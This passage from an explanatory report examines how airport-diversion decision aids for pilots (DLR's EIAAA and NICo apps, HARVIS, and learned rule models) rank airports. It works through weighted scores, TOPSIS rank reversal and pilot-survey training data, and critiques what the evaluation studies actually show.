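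Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If a pilot can confirm that Toulouse is 4 minutes closer and considers that enough to decide, it makes little difference how the program reached its ranking. That is reasonable for a decision that is never revisited. But the wind can change during a diversion, and a crew that wants to know whether the ranking still holds needs the criterion that actually determined it.

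The best experimental evidence comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right, and rely on it blindly when checking is not worth the effort. Across five studies, 731 online participants tried to identify which of four exits was the true exit of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

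In the first study, some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit and others also saw its path highlighted. The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares. Participants accepted more wrong answers when the same path appeared as a list of directions ("left, left, up") than when it was highlighted, and the list was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the program changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this accepted no wrong answers. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

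These results support short, visible comparisons over long written chains, at least when the problem is hard to solve unaided. However, the researchers gave every wrong answer a path that went through a wall, so anyone who checked could see the mistake. A diversion aid working from an old wind report would produce a chain with no visible flaw, and the pilot could find the error only by checking the 18 knots at Toulouse against another source.

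A maze also has one correct exit, whereas competent captains may disagree about how many minutes 5 knots are worth. Ouerdane argues more generally that preferences have no underlying truth for an explanation to convey, and that people partly construct them through reflection and discussion. This limits how far Fok and Weld's argument applies to a diversion, though Ouerdane was not replying to them. A pilot can check the flight times and the arithmetic, but accepting the trade-off is a judgement for which the pilot takes responsibility.

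### How many steps fit into a minute?

None of these researchers measured how quickly pilots can check a trade-off. The maze studies give only a rough idea of pace, because a maze is a different kind of task and the participants had nothing else to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes for 44 small and medium mazes or 22 large ones, an average of at most about 27 seconds per small or medium maze and 55 seconds per large one.

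The designers of the Alicante tower display aimed for controllers to read a new sequence and a brief reason in under 10 seconds. If a pilot needs 10 seconds to read a step and another 10 to compare the figures with the aircraft's data and make a judgement, three steps fit into an uninterrupted minute. Radio calls and checklists could easily reduce that to one or two. This estimate is a guess, but it is enough to rule out some designs. Explaining a ranked list of five airports takes at least four comparisons between neighbours on the list. At two steps each, that would take 2 minutes 40 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 20 nautical miles.

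A display should therefore give a single trade-off for the top two airports and show the imaginary airport only if the pilot asks. Pilots could also discuss the trade-offs in training, when there is time to decide whether 5 knots of crosswind are worth 4 minutes. In flight they would then mostly have to check the facts. But if the sick passenger's condition were getting worse, the crew would have to reconsider how much those 4 minutes matter.

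## The German Aerospace Center's airport assistants: explaining a weighted score

Two tablet apps from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) give each airport a weighted score and rank the airports by it, whereas Airbus's preference rules and the Canadian advisor start by comparing options in pairs. The Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA) changes its weights to suit the reason for the diversion. The other app, from DLR's single-pilot flight project NICo (Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit), counts all criteria equally unless the pilot changes the weights. People set the weights in both apps, but DLR researchers have also trained a model on pilots' survey answers, as *Wing of Wisdom* (Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies) describes.

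### Four modes, four sets of weights

EIAAA runs on a tablet mounted in the cockpit, which receives data from the aircraft's systems and, over a datalink, from the ground. It evaluates 16 categories of information throughout the flight, from runways and weather to airline rules and passenger handling. It also considers whether the crew knows the airport. The app suggests only airports where the aircraft can land within the limits set by its manufacturer, the authorities and the airline. If no airport qualifies, it suggests those with the lowest risk, and the crew decides which limit to exceed.

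The crew tells the app why it is diverting by choosing a mode:

| Mode | Situation | What counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Normal flight, in the background | Forecast weather, types of approach, capacity of the airport and airspace |
| Medical | Someone on board needs a hospital | Flight time, weather, medical care at the airport, travel time to the hospital |
| Technical | A fault prevents the planned flight, but the aircraft can fly safely for a while | Types of approach, flight time; also spare runway length and maintenance |
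| Land ASAP | The aircraft must land as soon as possible | Weather on landing, flight time, types of approach |

Niermann and colleagues developed the modes in workshops with professional pilots. A mode gives the captain a better reason for the weights than the numbers alone. For example, anyone can accept that flight time matters more than usual in a medical emergency.

It does not show how much more. In the weighted sum for Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen, raising the weight of flight time from 0.25 to 0.40 moved Agen from last place to first. With a weight of 0.30 and the rest split equally among the other criteria, Bordeaux would have stayed first. Both settings prioritise flight time. EIAAA displays the high-priority factors in the current mode and lets the crew change their priority, but a crew would need to see a result like this one to know that the exact setting matters.

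### What the rings and the table explain

EIAAA recommends three airports and shows them on a map, the best in green, the second in yellow and the third in pink. The higher an airport's rating, the fuller the ring around its symbol. If the app used the equal-weights scores, the rings would be 65 per cent full for Bordeaux, 60 for Toulouse and 50 for Agen, so a pilot could see at a glance that the first two were close.

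Niermann and colleagues decided against a threshold above which several airports would all count as "very useful", because the crew would then have to do its own analysis, which the app is supposed to make unnecessary. An airport one point behind the top one is therefore ranked second, even though an error in the wind forecast could easily change a score by more than a point.

Other DLR researchers recommended the opposite. Schmitz and Buch (2023), in *DLR-Projekt NICo*, talked 11 airline pilots through two diversions. In the first, a hydraulic failure with little urgency, the pilots' priorities differed so much that they ranked the availability of a backup anywhere from first to eighth out of nine criteria. In the second, where fuel was short and every airport had a drawback, some pilots ruled out airports that others chose. Schmitz and Buch concluded that there will not always be one best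 option for everybody, and suggested colouring airports on the map by fixed criteria and letting pilots decide which to examine first. That seems right when pilots disagree for good reasons, though a crew with a very sick passenger may prefer a list of three airports.

Below the map controls, EIAAA shows a table of the three airports, with the most heavily weighted parameters at the top. Some entries are yes or no, such as whether refuelling is available. Others use a five-point scale or give actual values, such as runway details. Pilots can touch an entry for more detail and check the source and age of the data.

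The criterion with the largest weight does not always have the most influence on a comparison between two airports, although Niermann and colleagues describe the top rows of the table as having the strongest influence on the selection. With flight time weighted at 0.40 and the other criteria at 0.20, Toulouse ranks just above Bordeaux. Flight time adds 0.16 to Toulouse's lead, while crosswind, with half the weight, subtracts 0.17. A pilot reading from the top would have no reason to think that crosswind made the bigger difference. To show that, the table would have to order its rows by how much each one contributes to the gap between the two airports' scores.

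In compare mode, the app greys out parameters that are the same for all three airports and moves them to the end. This helps to isolate the differences, but a parameter that is the same for only two airports is not moved. A pilot who wanted to know why Bordeaux ranks above Toulouse would still see medical services near the top because Agen's are limited, even though Bordeaux and Toulouse have the same services.

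The pilot can also replace the third airport with one of their choosing that is not on the list and see how it compares with the first two. Niermann and colleagues want crews to try this in normal flight, when they have time to question both their own choice and the app's.

### TOPSIS on the three airports

The NICo app ranks airports by distance, fuel on arrival, stop margin and crosswind. It uses TOPSIS (the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution). The app constructs two imaginary airports, one with the best value on every criterion and one with the worst. A real airport ranks high if it is close to the best imaginary airport and far from the worst.

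The running example has no fuel figures, but flight time can stand in for distance. In the standard version of TOPSIS, the program first makes minutes, metres and knots comparable by dividing each value by the combined size of all the values on that criterion:

r = x / √(B² + T² + A²)

Here x is one airport's value, and B, T and A are the values for Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen. For flight time the divisor is √(24² + 20² + 14²) = 34.2, so Bordeaux gets 24 / 34.2 = 0.70. The program multiplies each result by the criterion's weight, v = w × r, and calculates the distance to the best imaginary airport (d⁺) and the worst (d⁻):

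d⁺ = √[(v₁ − v₁⁺)² + (v₂ − v₂⁺)² + (v₃ − v₃⁺)²]

d⁻ = √[(v₁ − v₁⁻)² + (v₂ − v₂⁻)² + (v₃ − v₃⁻)²]

The subscripts stand for the three criteria, and the plus and minus signs mark the values of the best and worst imaginary airports. The final score is the closeness to the ideal:

C = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

It runs from 0 for the worst imaginary airport to 1 for the best. Equal weights shrink both distances by the same factor and so cancel out, which is why the table leaves them out:

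| | Flight time | Stop margin | Crosswind | d⁺ | d⁻ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agen | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Toulouse | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The best imaginary airport is 14 minutes away, with a stop margin of 1,100 m and a crosswind of 6 knots. The worst is 24 minutes away, with a stop margin of 250 m and a crosswind of 18 knots. Bordeaux ranks first because it has a fairly long stop margin and a light crosswind, though it is the furthest away. Airbus's rules rank Toulouse first on the same data.

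The criteria differ in influence even though their weights are equal. The gap between the best and worst airport is 0.59 for stop margin and 0.58 for crosswind, but only 0.29 for flight time, because the three flight times are proportionally closer together. A pilot who sees four equal weights on the screen could easily assume that flight time counts as much as crosswind.

Fuel on arrival would behave similarly. Suppose the aircraft burns 40 kg a minute, so that it lands at Agen with 400 kg more than at Bordeaux. Those 400 kg make a difference of 0.07 on the TOPSIS scale if the aircraft has 4,000 kg on board now, and 0.31 if it has 1,500 kg. It makes sense for fuel to matter more when there is less of it, but the displayed weight would be the same in both cases.

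### How removing Bordeaux reverses the other two

If Bordeaux cannot accept the flight, as East Midlands could not accept the Boeing 787 in 2023, the program recalculates with the remaining two airports and gives Toulouse 0.53 and Agen 0.47. Agen ranked above Toulouse while Bordeaux was on the list and now ranks below it, although nothing about either airport has changed.

This is called rank reversal, and here it comes from the divisors. Toulouse has 850 m more stop margin than Agen. Bordeaux's 900 m stop margin made the divisor for that criterion larger, so the 850 m counted as 0.59 with Bordeaux on the list and counts as 0.75 without it. Agen's combined advantage in flight time and crosswind grows less, from 0.61 to 0.68, so Toulouse's advantage is now larger. Bordeaux's light crosswind had added little to the crosswind divisor, so removing Bordeaux changes that divisor little.

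"Agen is better than Toulouse" is therefore a poor justification for choosing Agen. If the copilot asks why, the captain can say that Agen is six minutes closer and has 12 knots less crosswind, but both facts are still true when Toulouse ranks first. A faithful answer would have to add that Agen ranks higher as long as Bordeaux, with its 900 m stop margin, is on the list, and no captain could give an investigator that reason.

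The reversal also happens just when a crew needs its fallback. A crew flying to Bordeaux might brief Agen as its fallback because Agen is second on the list, but if Bordeaux drops out, the app would recommend Toulouse.

A third airport can justify reversing the order of two others. Several of the pilots whom Schmitz and Buch interviewed wanted somewhere else to go if a landing failed, so having Bordeaux nearby could make Agen more attractive. TOPSIS does not take this into account. The same 900 m would have the same effect on the divisor if it belonged to an airport too far from Agen to serve as a backup.

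The weighted sum similarly reversed Bordeaux and Toulouse when Agen was removed. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, propose changes to the original TOPSIS algorithm to prevent such reversals. Fixed scales would also prevent reversals in TOPSIS, as they do in the weighted sum, provided that the best and worst values are fixed too. For example, the scales could run from 0 to 60 minutes, 0 to 2,000 m and 0 to 30 knots. Agen then scores 0.55 and Toulouse 0.54, with or without Bordeaux. But if the scale for stop margin ends at 1,500 m, Toulouse leads by 0.59 to 0.56. The order therefore depends on the scales chosen, but pilots can at least discuss them before the flight, and they will not change during a diversion.

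With dozens of airports in the calculation, removing one would usually change the divisors much less than it does with three. The risk is greater if the program ranks only a shortlist, or only the airports left after the pilot applies filters.

### Bars that show the differences

Paul and colleagues tested a comparison view in an earlier desktop version of the NICo app. The pilot chooses a reference airport, and bars show how the others differ from it on each criterion. Green bars mark improvements and red bars mark drawbacks, so a shorter distance and a longer stop margin are both green. With Toulouse as the reference, Agen would have green bars for flight time and crosswind and a red one for stop margin.

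This chart is a contrastive explanation, and a pilot can check each bar against the data. The height of a bar is harder to interpret, because the program scales each criterion to its largest value. If the largest difference in each criterion filled the chart, Agen's six-minute advantage and its 850 m disadvantage would have bars of the same height. Adding a distant airport would shrink the bar for the six minutes, although the six minutes would matter just as much to the passenger.

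A program also can't easily replace the bars with each criterion's contribution to the TOPSIS score. TOPSIS squares the differences, takes roots and divides one distance by another, so Bordeaux's lead over Toulouse does not split neatly into gains and losses as it does in a weighted sum. The program can still remove one criterion at a time and compare the rankings. Without crosswind, Toulouse comes first with 0.77 and Bordeaux second with 0.58. This confirms that crosswind was decisive, and a pilot can use the result to explain the choice.

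The desktop version explains excluded runways better. It colours them red, and when the user moves the cursor over one, it shows the reason, such as a crosswind above the limit or a landing distance longer than the runway.

### What the studies measured

Paul and colleagues tested the desktop version with 14 pilots in video calls. The pilots could not operate the software themselves because they did not have it. Each worked alone and did not have to fly the aircraft. They dealt with two non-urgent faults: a jammed rudder between Stockholm and Rome, and a hydraulic leak between Marseille and Stavanger. Afterwards they rated the functions on a four-point scale.

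For the second flight, eleven rated the software's support in choosing an airport favourably. They found the comparison view the least helpful function and among the harder ones to use. Most called it very complex and thought it would take practice, and four said that the scaling made the bars harder to interpret. One wanted to exclude airports and have the bars rescaled. That would make the bars easier to read, but the ranking could reverse if the program also recalculated the TOPSIS scores.

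The study was useful for finding such problems, but it could not show that the software led to better or faster decisions, because no pilot made the same decision without it. Ratings of how easy the software is to use are also weak evidence when the pilots only watched someone else use it.

The third NICo study was more realistic. González Cabeza and colleagues put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator and gave each pilot a tablet with the app. Shortly after take-off the flaps stuck partly extended, which increased fuel consumption and landing distance, and the weather was poor at several airports. Each pilot could change the weights on their own tablet, but the tablets did not synchronise, so the two pilots could see different rankings of the same airports. This might start a useful discussion or waste time, depending on whether they noticed why the rankings differed.

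After the flight, 12 of the 14 pilots completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. The average score was 7.41 on a scale from 0 to 100, which the paper describes as fairly low. Its abstract concludes that the app "lowers the workload in a potentially stressful situation".

The data do not support that conclusion. No crew flew the scenario without the app, so nobody knows what the score would have been without it. It might still have been low, because the fault was not time-critical and two pilots shared the work. González Cabeza and colleagues compare their result with the study in which separated pilots felt overwhelmed, but besides having no app, those pilots had a different scenario and did not share a cockpit. In their discussion, they make the weaker claim that the app is not an additional burden, but supporting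 that would require the same missing comparison.

A score of 7.41 is also surprisingly low for a flap failure in bad weather. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 100, but the usual printed form divides each scale into 20 steps, and the score may have been counted in those. It would then be about 37 out of 100, which would matter to anyone comparing the figure with other studies.

In a press release about the trial, DLR (2025) adds that 11 of the 14 pilots said the app helped them decide more quickly. This is encouraging, but it is the pilots' impression rather than a measured time. The pilots were volunteers, and the two members of each crew experienced the same flight, so their answers are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be.

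There is even less evidence for EIAAA. Niermann and colleagues discussed the interface with 18 airline pilots in several workshops, and the pilots had no clear preference about how much of the screen the map should occupy. Some relied on the map, while others used the aircraft's own navigation display. According to the abstract, simulations and preliminary evaluations show a significant reduction in cognitive load, but the paper reports no measurement of it.

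DLR is developing the assistant further in a project that runs from 2025 to 2027. According to DLR's *Hawkeye* project page, pilots will fly several simulator scenarios both with and without the app, and crews will later try it on long-haul flights with European airlines. The simulator comparison could finally test the claim that the app reduces workload, especially if half the crews fly with the app first. In its *Hawkeye* exhibit description, DLR already tells visitors that they can experience how such support reduces workload.

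### Airports ahead of the aircraft

EIAAA's score favors airports ahead of the aircraft over those it is flying away from. Niermann and colleagues explain that the crew has already prepared for the route ahead and is in contact with air traffic control, and that the flight management system has the route's waypoints. They also note that the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decides.

That last reason can be strong. Suppose one airport is 60 nautical miles behind an aircraft flying at 450 knots, and another is 75 miles ahead. If we ignore the turn and the descent, the airport behind is eight minutes away and the one ahead is ten. If the crew flies on for one minute before deciding, it will reach either airport ten minutes after the problem began. If it flies on for five minutes, it will reach the airport behind 18 minutes after the problem began, but the one ahead still after ten.

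But this argument is about time, which the app can calculate. It could add an assumed two minutes of decision time to each route and rank the airports by when the aircraft would land. A further bonus for being ahead would count the same advantage twice. The two-minute allowance should also shrink if the app helps the crew decide faster, because they would fly less far before turning back.

Niermann and colleagues also found that crews more readily accept an airport ahead, especially within about 30 degrees of the current direction of flight. They note that people favour options in the direction they are moving even when the best one is behind them, just as passengers overlook the emergency exit behind their seat. EIAAA still analyses the airports behind the aircraft.

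Schmitz and Buch's first scenario suggests how strong this tendency might be. The hydraulic failure occurred over the Bay of Biscay, on a flight from Dublin to Vigo in Spain. Dublin was closer than Lisbon, which lay beyond Vigo. Yet only three of the 11 pilots mentioned returning to Dublin, while six considered Lisbon and four chose it. However, Lisbon was also the planned alternate, and some pilots knew it well. Some of those who didn't mention Dublin may also have considered and rejected it.

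Niermann and colleagues want the app to match how pilots think because that makes it easier to trust in normal flight. But the app should also find what the crew has missed, and agreement with pilots is a poor test of that. DLR says on the project page that crews often choose nearby or familiar airports when better ones may exist. If the app ranks an airport lower because crews dislike turning round, it repeats their bias and makes it seem more authoritative because it was calculated.

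The practical advantages of the route ahead can stay in the score as separate criteria that the crew can inspect. How readily crews accept an airport should affect only how the app presents it. If the best airport is behind, the app could display "Behind you: 3 min sooner if you turn now", giving the crew a reason to consider an option it might otherwise dismiss. The crew of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 passed nearer airports on its way to Vienna, and a preference for airports ahead would have lowered the score of each one once it was behind the aircraft.

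## Rankings learned from data: deep learning, rule learners and pilot surveys

People chose the weights in DLR's airport assistants and wrote the rules in Airbus's system, so a pilot who objects to a threshold can ask after the flight why someone chose it. When a program learns a ranking from examples, it keeps whatever thresholds best reproduce those examples, without anyone choosing them. To dispute the ranking, a pilot would need to know where the examples came from and who decided which airport was right in each.

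### HARVIS: learned routes in a hand-ordered list

HARVIS was an EU-funded project on digital assistants for single-pilot flights. *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022) describes its rerouting assistant, which partly uses deep learning (neural networks with several layers). When the emergency is not urgent, one set of networks uses an airport's weather report to predict which runway the aircraft will land on, and another network predicts the flight path to that runway. The team trained the networks on past flights from the tracking site FlightRadar24 and on archived weather reports. In a severe emergency, a conventional search algorithm finds the paths instead.

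The assistant doesn't learn its ranking from data but orders the airports by parameters its designers chose, such as distance, flight time, fuel, weather and runway length. A pilot who asks why Toulouse ranks above Bordeaux can therefore get an answer in familiar terms. But the flight time may come from a network that predicts what aircraft usually do in similar weather, and such a prediction may not suit an aircraft with a fault. Bejarano and colleagues say the training data still need crosswind and runway characteristics. A display should at least mark which figures are predictions.

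The assistant runs on a tablet to the pilot's left. It lists the airports, colours the good and bad values, and gives details by touch or voice. The pilot can change the parameters to reorder the list. Eight professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, on a flight from Málaga to Munich. On average they took 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after an engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds when a passenger was sick. Bejarano and colleagues consider these times short, but no pilot made either decision without the assistant for comparison.

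For the engine failure, the paper describes six of the eight choices, and only one of those pilots took the airport at the top of the list. Two preferred the longer runways at the second and third airports. Two flew further to familiar airports with maintenance hangars, and one went on to a big airport. With the sick passenger, half the pilots chose a big airport further away because they expected better help there. A captain could defend any of these choices, so they are weak evidence against the list, but they do suggest that its preset priorities differed from the pilots'.

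All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven said they would use it in operations. But they complained that it displayed too much data, which added to their workload, and they wanted fewer airports on the list. Half wanted a more visual display, such as a map. They also missed having a colleague to argue with, because the assistant presented raw information and never challenged their reasons for choosing an airport. A contrastive explanation might provide that challenge by showing what the pilot's choice would give up compared with the top airport.

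### Asking 46 pilots to rank airports

DLR is developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which could use a learned model to recommend an airport. One way to get examples for training such a model is to ask pilots. In an online survey in October and November 2022, 46 participants ranked three airports in each of twelve scenarios, though some skipped scenarios. For each airport, participants saw the stop margin, runway condition, crosswind, tailwind, number of runways, distance from the original destination and fuel left on arrival. Two-letter codes replaced the airports' names so that pilots could not favour places they knew.

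The survey gave no reason for the diversion and described the aircraft as having no faults, whereas Airbus's preference rules depend on the reason for diverting. A model trained only on the survey answers cannot learn that a sick passenger makes medical services more important, because no scenario mentioned sick passengers or medical services.

The pilots had clear favourites in most scenarios, but in two of them the leading airports were close. To get one right answer per scenario, Djartov and colleagues combined the rankings into a score:

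score = R₁ + R₂/2 + R₃/3

Here R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the numbers of pilots who ranked the airport first, second and third. An invented vote on the running example shows how much depends on this formula:

| | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | 16 | 26 | 4 | 30.3 |
| Toulouse | 18 | 4 | 24 | 28.0 |
| Agen | 12 | 16 | 18 | 26.0 |

Toulouse has the most first places, but the model would receive only "Bordeaux" as the right answer, even though 30 of the 46 pilots preferred another airport.

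Djartov and colleagues also correlated the scores with each criterion. Stop margin had the strongest correlation, 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Distance from the original destination had a correlation of 0.38, so more distant airports tended to score higher. Pilots are unlikely to want a more distant airport for its own sake. The designers wanted difficult trade-offs, so they may have given the more distant airports better runways. A model could still learn the pattern. These figures are also unreliable because each is an average of correlations calculated from only three airports at a time.

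### How a learning classifier system decides

Djartov and colleagues trained a learning classifier system, which evolves a set of if-then rules. Each rule has a condition that determines which scenarios it applies to, an airport to choose, and a formula that predicts how good the choice will be. When too few rules cover a scenario, the program creates new ones that apply to it. It compares the rules' predictions with the right answer and gives accurate rules a higher fitness. It also makes new rules by mixing two existing ones and changing some values at random, and it is more likely to pick fitter rules for this. When the set is full, it deletes mostly weak rules.

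Several rules can apply to the same scenario. For each airport, the program averages the predictions of the rules that choose it, weighted by their fitness:

P = (F₁p₁ + F₂p₂ + …) / (F₁ + F₂ + …)

Suppose two rules choose Bordeaux. One predicts a value of 0.9 but has a fitness of only 0.2, and the other predicts 0.3 with a fitness of 0.8. Bordeaux's score is the average weighted by fitness, 0.42. If a single rule chooses Toulouse and predicts 0.5, Toulouse ranks first, although the highest single prediction was for Bordeaux. A display that showed only one of these rules would report it accurately but explain the result incompletely.

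The tuned system had 163 rules and found the right airport in 55 to 60 per cent of cases. Random guessing among three airports would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

### Twelve scenarios become 7,140

Twelve scenarios are too few to train a model, so most of the examples behind that result were artificial. Djartov and colleagues recombined the 36 surveyed airports into 988 new scenarios and labelled each by its similarity to the originals. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) used 7,140 scenarios, which is the number of ways to choose three airports from 36. Pilots had ranked only twelve of those combinations. For each of the others, the program found the most similar surveyed scenario, matched its airports to those in the new scenario, and calculated the new scores from the surveyed ones, giving closer matches more weight.

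They also changed the formula that combines the pilots' rankings, to reduce ties. Fuel and stop margin then appeared more influential, though the pilots' answers had not changed.

The study compared a neural network with two learning classifier systems. In one, each rule's condition is a hyperrectangle, with a lower and an upper bound on every input. In the other, it is a hyperellipsoid, a rounded region where the limit on one input can depend on another. For example, a rule can allow more crosswind when the stop margin is longer.

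| Model | Overall accuracy | Right airport listed first | Listed second | Listed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperellipsoid rules | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Neural network | 82.2% | 85.7% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Hyperrectangle rules | 78.3% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 75.8% |

The hyperrectangle rules did almost eight points worse when the right airport was listed third in the input than when it was listed first, although the order should make no difference. Some of the gap may arise because certain airports were listed third more often. The designers could test this by shuffling the three airports and checking whether the recommendation changes.

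The 86.3 per cent figure measures how well a model reproduces the labelling formula on new combinations of familiar airports, not how well it agrees with pilots. Quintero Guzman and colleagues put a random 20 per cent of the scenarios in the test set, but every airport appears in 595 of the 7,140 combinations, so the training data also included the test airports. A harder test would leave one surveyed scenario out of training, along with every combination containing its airports, and compare the model's choice with the pilots' votes. That would give only twelve results, but each would compare the model with a judgement that pilots had made.

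### What agreement with pilots can show

Perfect agreement with the survey would not show that the pilots were right. They answered without flying an aircraft, and no landing tested their choices. They may also share habits that a good decision aid should correct, such as overlooking airports behind the aircraft, and a model that learned perfectly from the pilots would copy those habits.

Disagreement with pilots is still useful as a warning. If nearly all of them reject an airport that the model recommends, the designers should find out why before anyone flies with the model. An accuracy figure can't provide this warning, because near ties and dangerous recommendations count as equal errors. The best model in the 2026 comparison would get about 195 of 1,428 test scenarios wrong, and it matters whether the airports it chose in those scenarios were nearly as good as the correct ones or had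 runways that were barely long enough.

### ExACT-MCDM: emergencies labelled by a formula

Djartov (2025), in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, moved away from learning directly from pilots' choices. The disagreements in the survey had surprised Djartov, who asks whether pilots have enough experience of rare emergencies to serve as experts on them. The thesis proposes ExACT-MCDM (Explainable, Adaptive, Context-aware, Time-critical Multi-Criteria Decision-Making), in which experts write a scoring function once, a simulator generates emergencies, the function ranks the airports in each, and a model learns to predict the rankings.

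The simulator combines European flight plans with archived winds and real airport data. It adds bad weather, engine failures, fuel leaks and medical emergencies, then offers the five nearest airports. Djartov generated 250,000 scenarios for each dataset.

The scoring function separates safety criteria from preferences such as distance. Most safety criteria have a soft threshold, beyond which an airport collects penalty points, and a hard threshold. The function scales the safety and preference totals from 0 to 1, adds them together, and adds another 1 for every hard threshold the airport breaks. The lowest score wins. Djartov works through an example:

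| | Airport 1 | Airport 2 | Airport 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 1,200 m | 600 m | 2,000 m |
| Cloud ceiling | 400 ft | 80 ft | 600 ft |
| Crosswind | 15 kt | 40 kt | 8 kt |
| Stop margin | 150 m | −50 m | 200 m |
| Fuel reserve margin | 1,200 kg | 200 kg | 1,800 kg |
| Safety total | 0.207 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard thresholds broken | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference total | 0.778 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **0.985** | **5.000** | **1.000** |

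Airport 1 is worse than Airport 3 on all five safety criteria, but it wins by 0.015 because it is closer to the aircraft and to the original destination. Djartov defends this by arguing that breaking a soft threshold calls for more attention but is still safe enough. A captain might disagree, and can identify the exact point of disagreement.

A reader can also find mistakes. The hard threshold for fuel is 300 kg, so Airport 2, with 200 kg, breaks five thresholds and should score 6, though this doesn't change the order. If Airport 2 drops out and the function rescales the totals for the remaining two, Airport 1 has the worse safety total and Airport 3 the worse preference total, so they tie at exactly 1. A reader can work this out by hand from the formula, but it would be much harder to discover from a model trained on the formula's output.

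The labels come from a formula, and Djartov acted as the whole expert panel, with feedback from pilots and colleagues at DLR. A model that matches every label has therefore learned one researcher's scoring function. Finding out whether other experts accept that function would require a separate test.

### Why train a model if the formula exists?

Djartov answers that simulating fuel and weather takes too long in an emergency, while a trained model responds almost at once. But the factors listed for the model already include the estimated fuel and runway length needed for each airport. Once a computer has those estimates, it can apply the scoring function just as quickly, and the explanation would come directly from the formula.

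A learned model is more useful when the weather is uncertain. Djartov altered the weather in each scenario to imitate forecasting errors and labelled the airports by the altered conditions. In the dataset that the thesis treats as most realistic, this changed the best airport in 40.8 per cent of scenarios, so a formula applied to the forecast would pick the wrong airport in those cases. A model might learn which airports tend to stay near the top of the ranking when the wind changes.

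The thesis measures changes to the whole list with NDCG, a score on which 1 means the correct order. The best of five airports is worth 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. Each airport's points count for less the lower it appears:

NDCG = [r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + … + r₅/log₂6] / (the same sum for the correct order)

These scores can look misleadingly high, because a random order scores 0.81 on average and a completely reversed list scores 0.61. The altered weather reduced the score in the realistic dataset to 0.906, about halfway between the scores for the correct order and a random one.

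Djartov altered each scenario only once for these tests, so each label gives the best airport in one possible version of the weather. According to the thesis, practical use needs several versions per scenario. With a hundred versions, a display could show that Bordeaux came first in 60 and Toulouse in 35, so the crew would know how much the ranking depends on the forecast.

Djartov concludes that training models to rank the airports suits the problem better than training them to name the best one. Ranking also shortens the rules. A model that names the best of five airports takes four facts about the flight and 15 about each airport, or 79 inputs. A rule learner that scores each airport separately needs only 19, and the order of the airports in the input no longer matters.

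But the training replaces the scores with evenly spaced ranks. In the example above, the step from Airport 1 to Airport 3 would be as large as the step from Airport 3 to Airport 2, whose runway is 50 m too short. A crew therefore cannot tell from the learned score which airports are acceptable, so the system still has to check the hard limits separately.

### How many rules can a person check?

Researchers often choose rule learners because people can read the rules. Quintero Guzman and colleagues judged explainability by the form of each model and did not test whether pilots could follow the models. They describe hyperellipsoid conditions as difficult to interpret, but recommend the model that uses them as the best balance of accuracy and transparency, preferably with extra explanation tools.

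The rules are difficult to review because they are long. With seven properties for each of three airports, a hyperrectangle rule can have 42 bounds, while a hyperellipsoid needs 21 numbers for its centre and up to 231 for its shape. The earlier system had 163 rules, and that many hyperrectangle rules could contain 6,846 bounds. Each bound is readable, but no pilot could review them all, and neither could most designers.

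Djartov's thesis limits its simple models to 20 rules or 20 small decision trees, and classes a system of about 650 rules among the models built for performance. Even 20 trees may be too many to read in flight. Using each tree means answering two yes-or-no questions about an airport, so comparing two airports takes 80 answers. At five seconds per answer, that takes nearly seven minutes, almost half the flight to Agen.

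The total number of rules matters less to a pilot if only one short rule decides each case. Airbus's system could contain hundreds of preference statements and still explain Toulouse's lead over Bordeaux with one. The designers do need to examine the whole set, because rules can conflict, but a computer can help them, for example by searching for any scenario in which the rules recommend an airport with a negative stop margin.

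A learned rule also does not show why its bounds are where they are. The 36 surveyed airports supply at most 36 different stop margins, however many scenarios the researchers build from them. If none of those margins falls between 200 and 400 m, a bound at 210 m fits the 7,140 scenarios just as well as one at 390 m, yet Agen, with its 250 m, would pass one and fail the other. A pilot can therefore confirm that Agen fails a bound without having any reason to accept the bound.

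### A rule the model uses and a rule fitted afterwards

Designers can also keep an opaque model and explain it by examining how its inputs affect its outputs. One method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one input across the scenarios and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Quintero Guzman and colleagues applied it to all three of their models and found that landing performance, the code for runway conditions, was among the most influential inputs. The method helps designers spot a model that depends on something irrelevant, but it averages over many scenarios, and a crew needs an explanation for the one they are in.

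SHAP, one of the explanation tools in Djartov's thesis, can divide a single prediction among its inputs. For each input, it averages how much the prediction changes when the model receives that input's actual value, across the different orders in which the inputs could be added. The result might be that crosswind lowered Toulouse's score by 0.2. That figure depends on which values stand in for inputs the model has not yet received, and it does not show the crew how far the wind must ease before Toulouse moves ahead.

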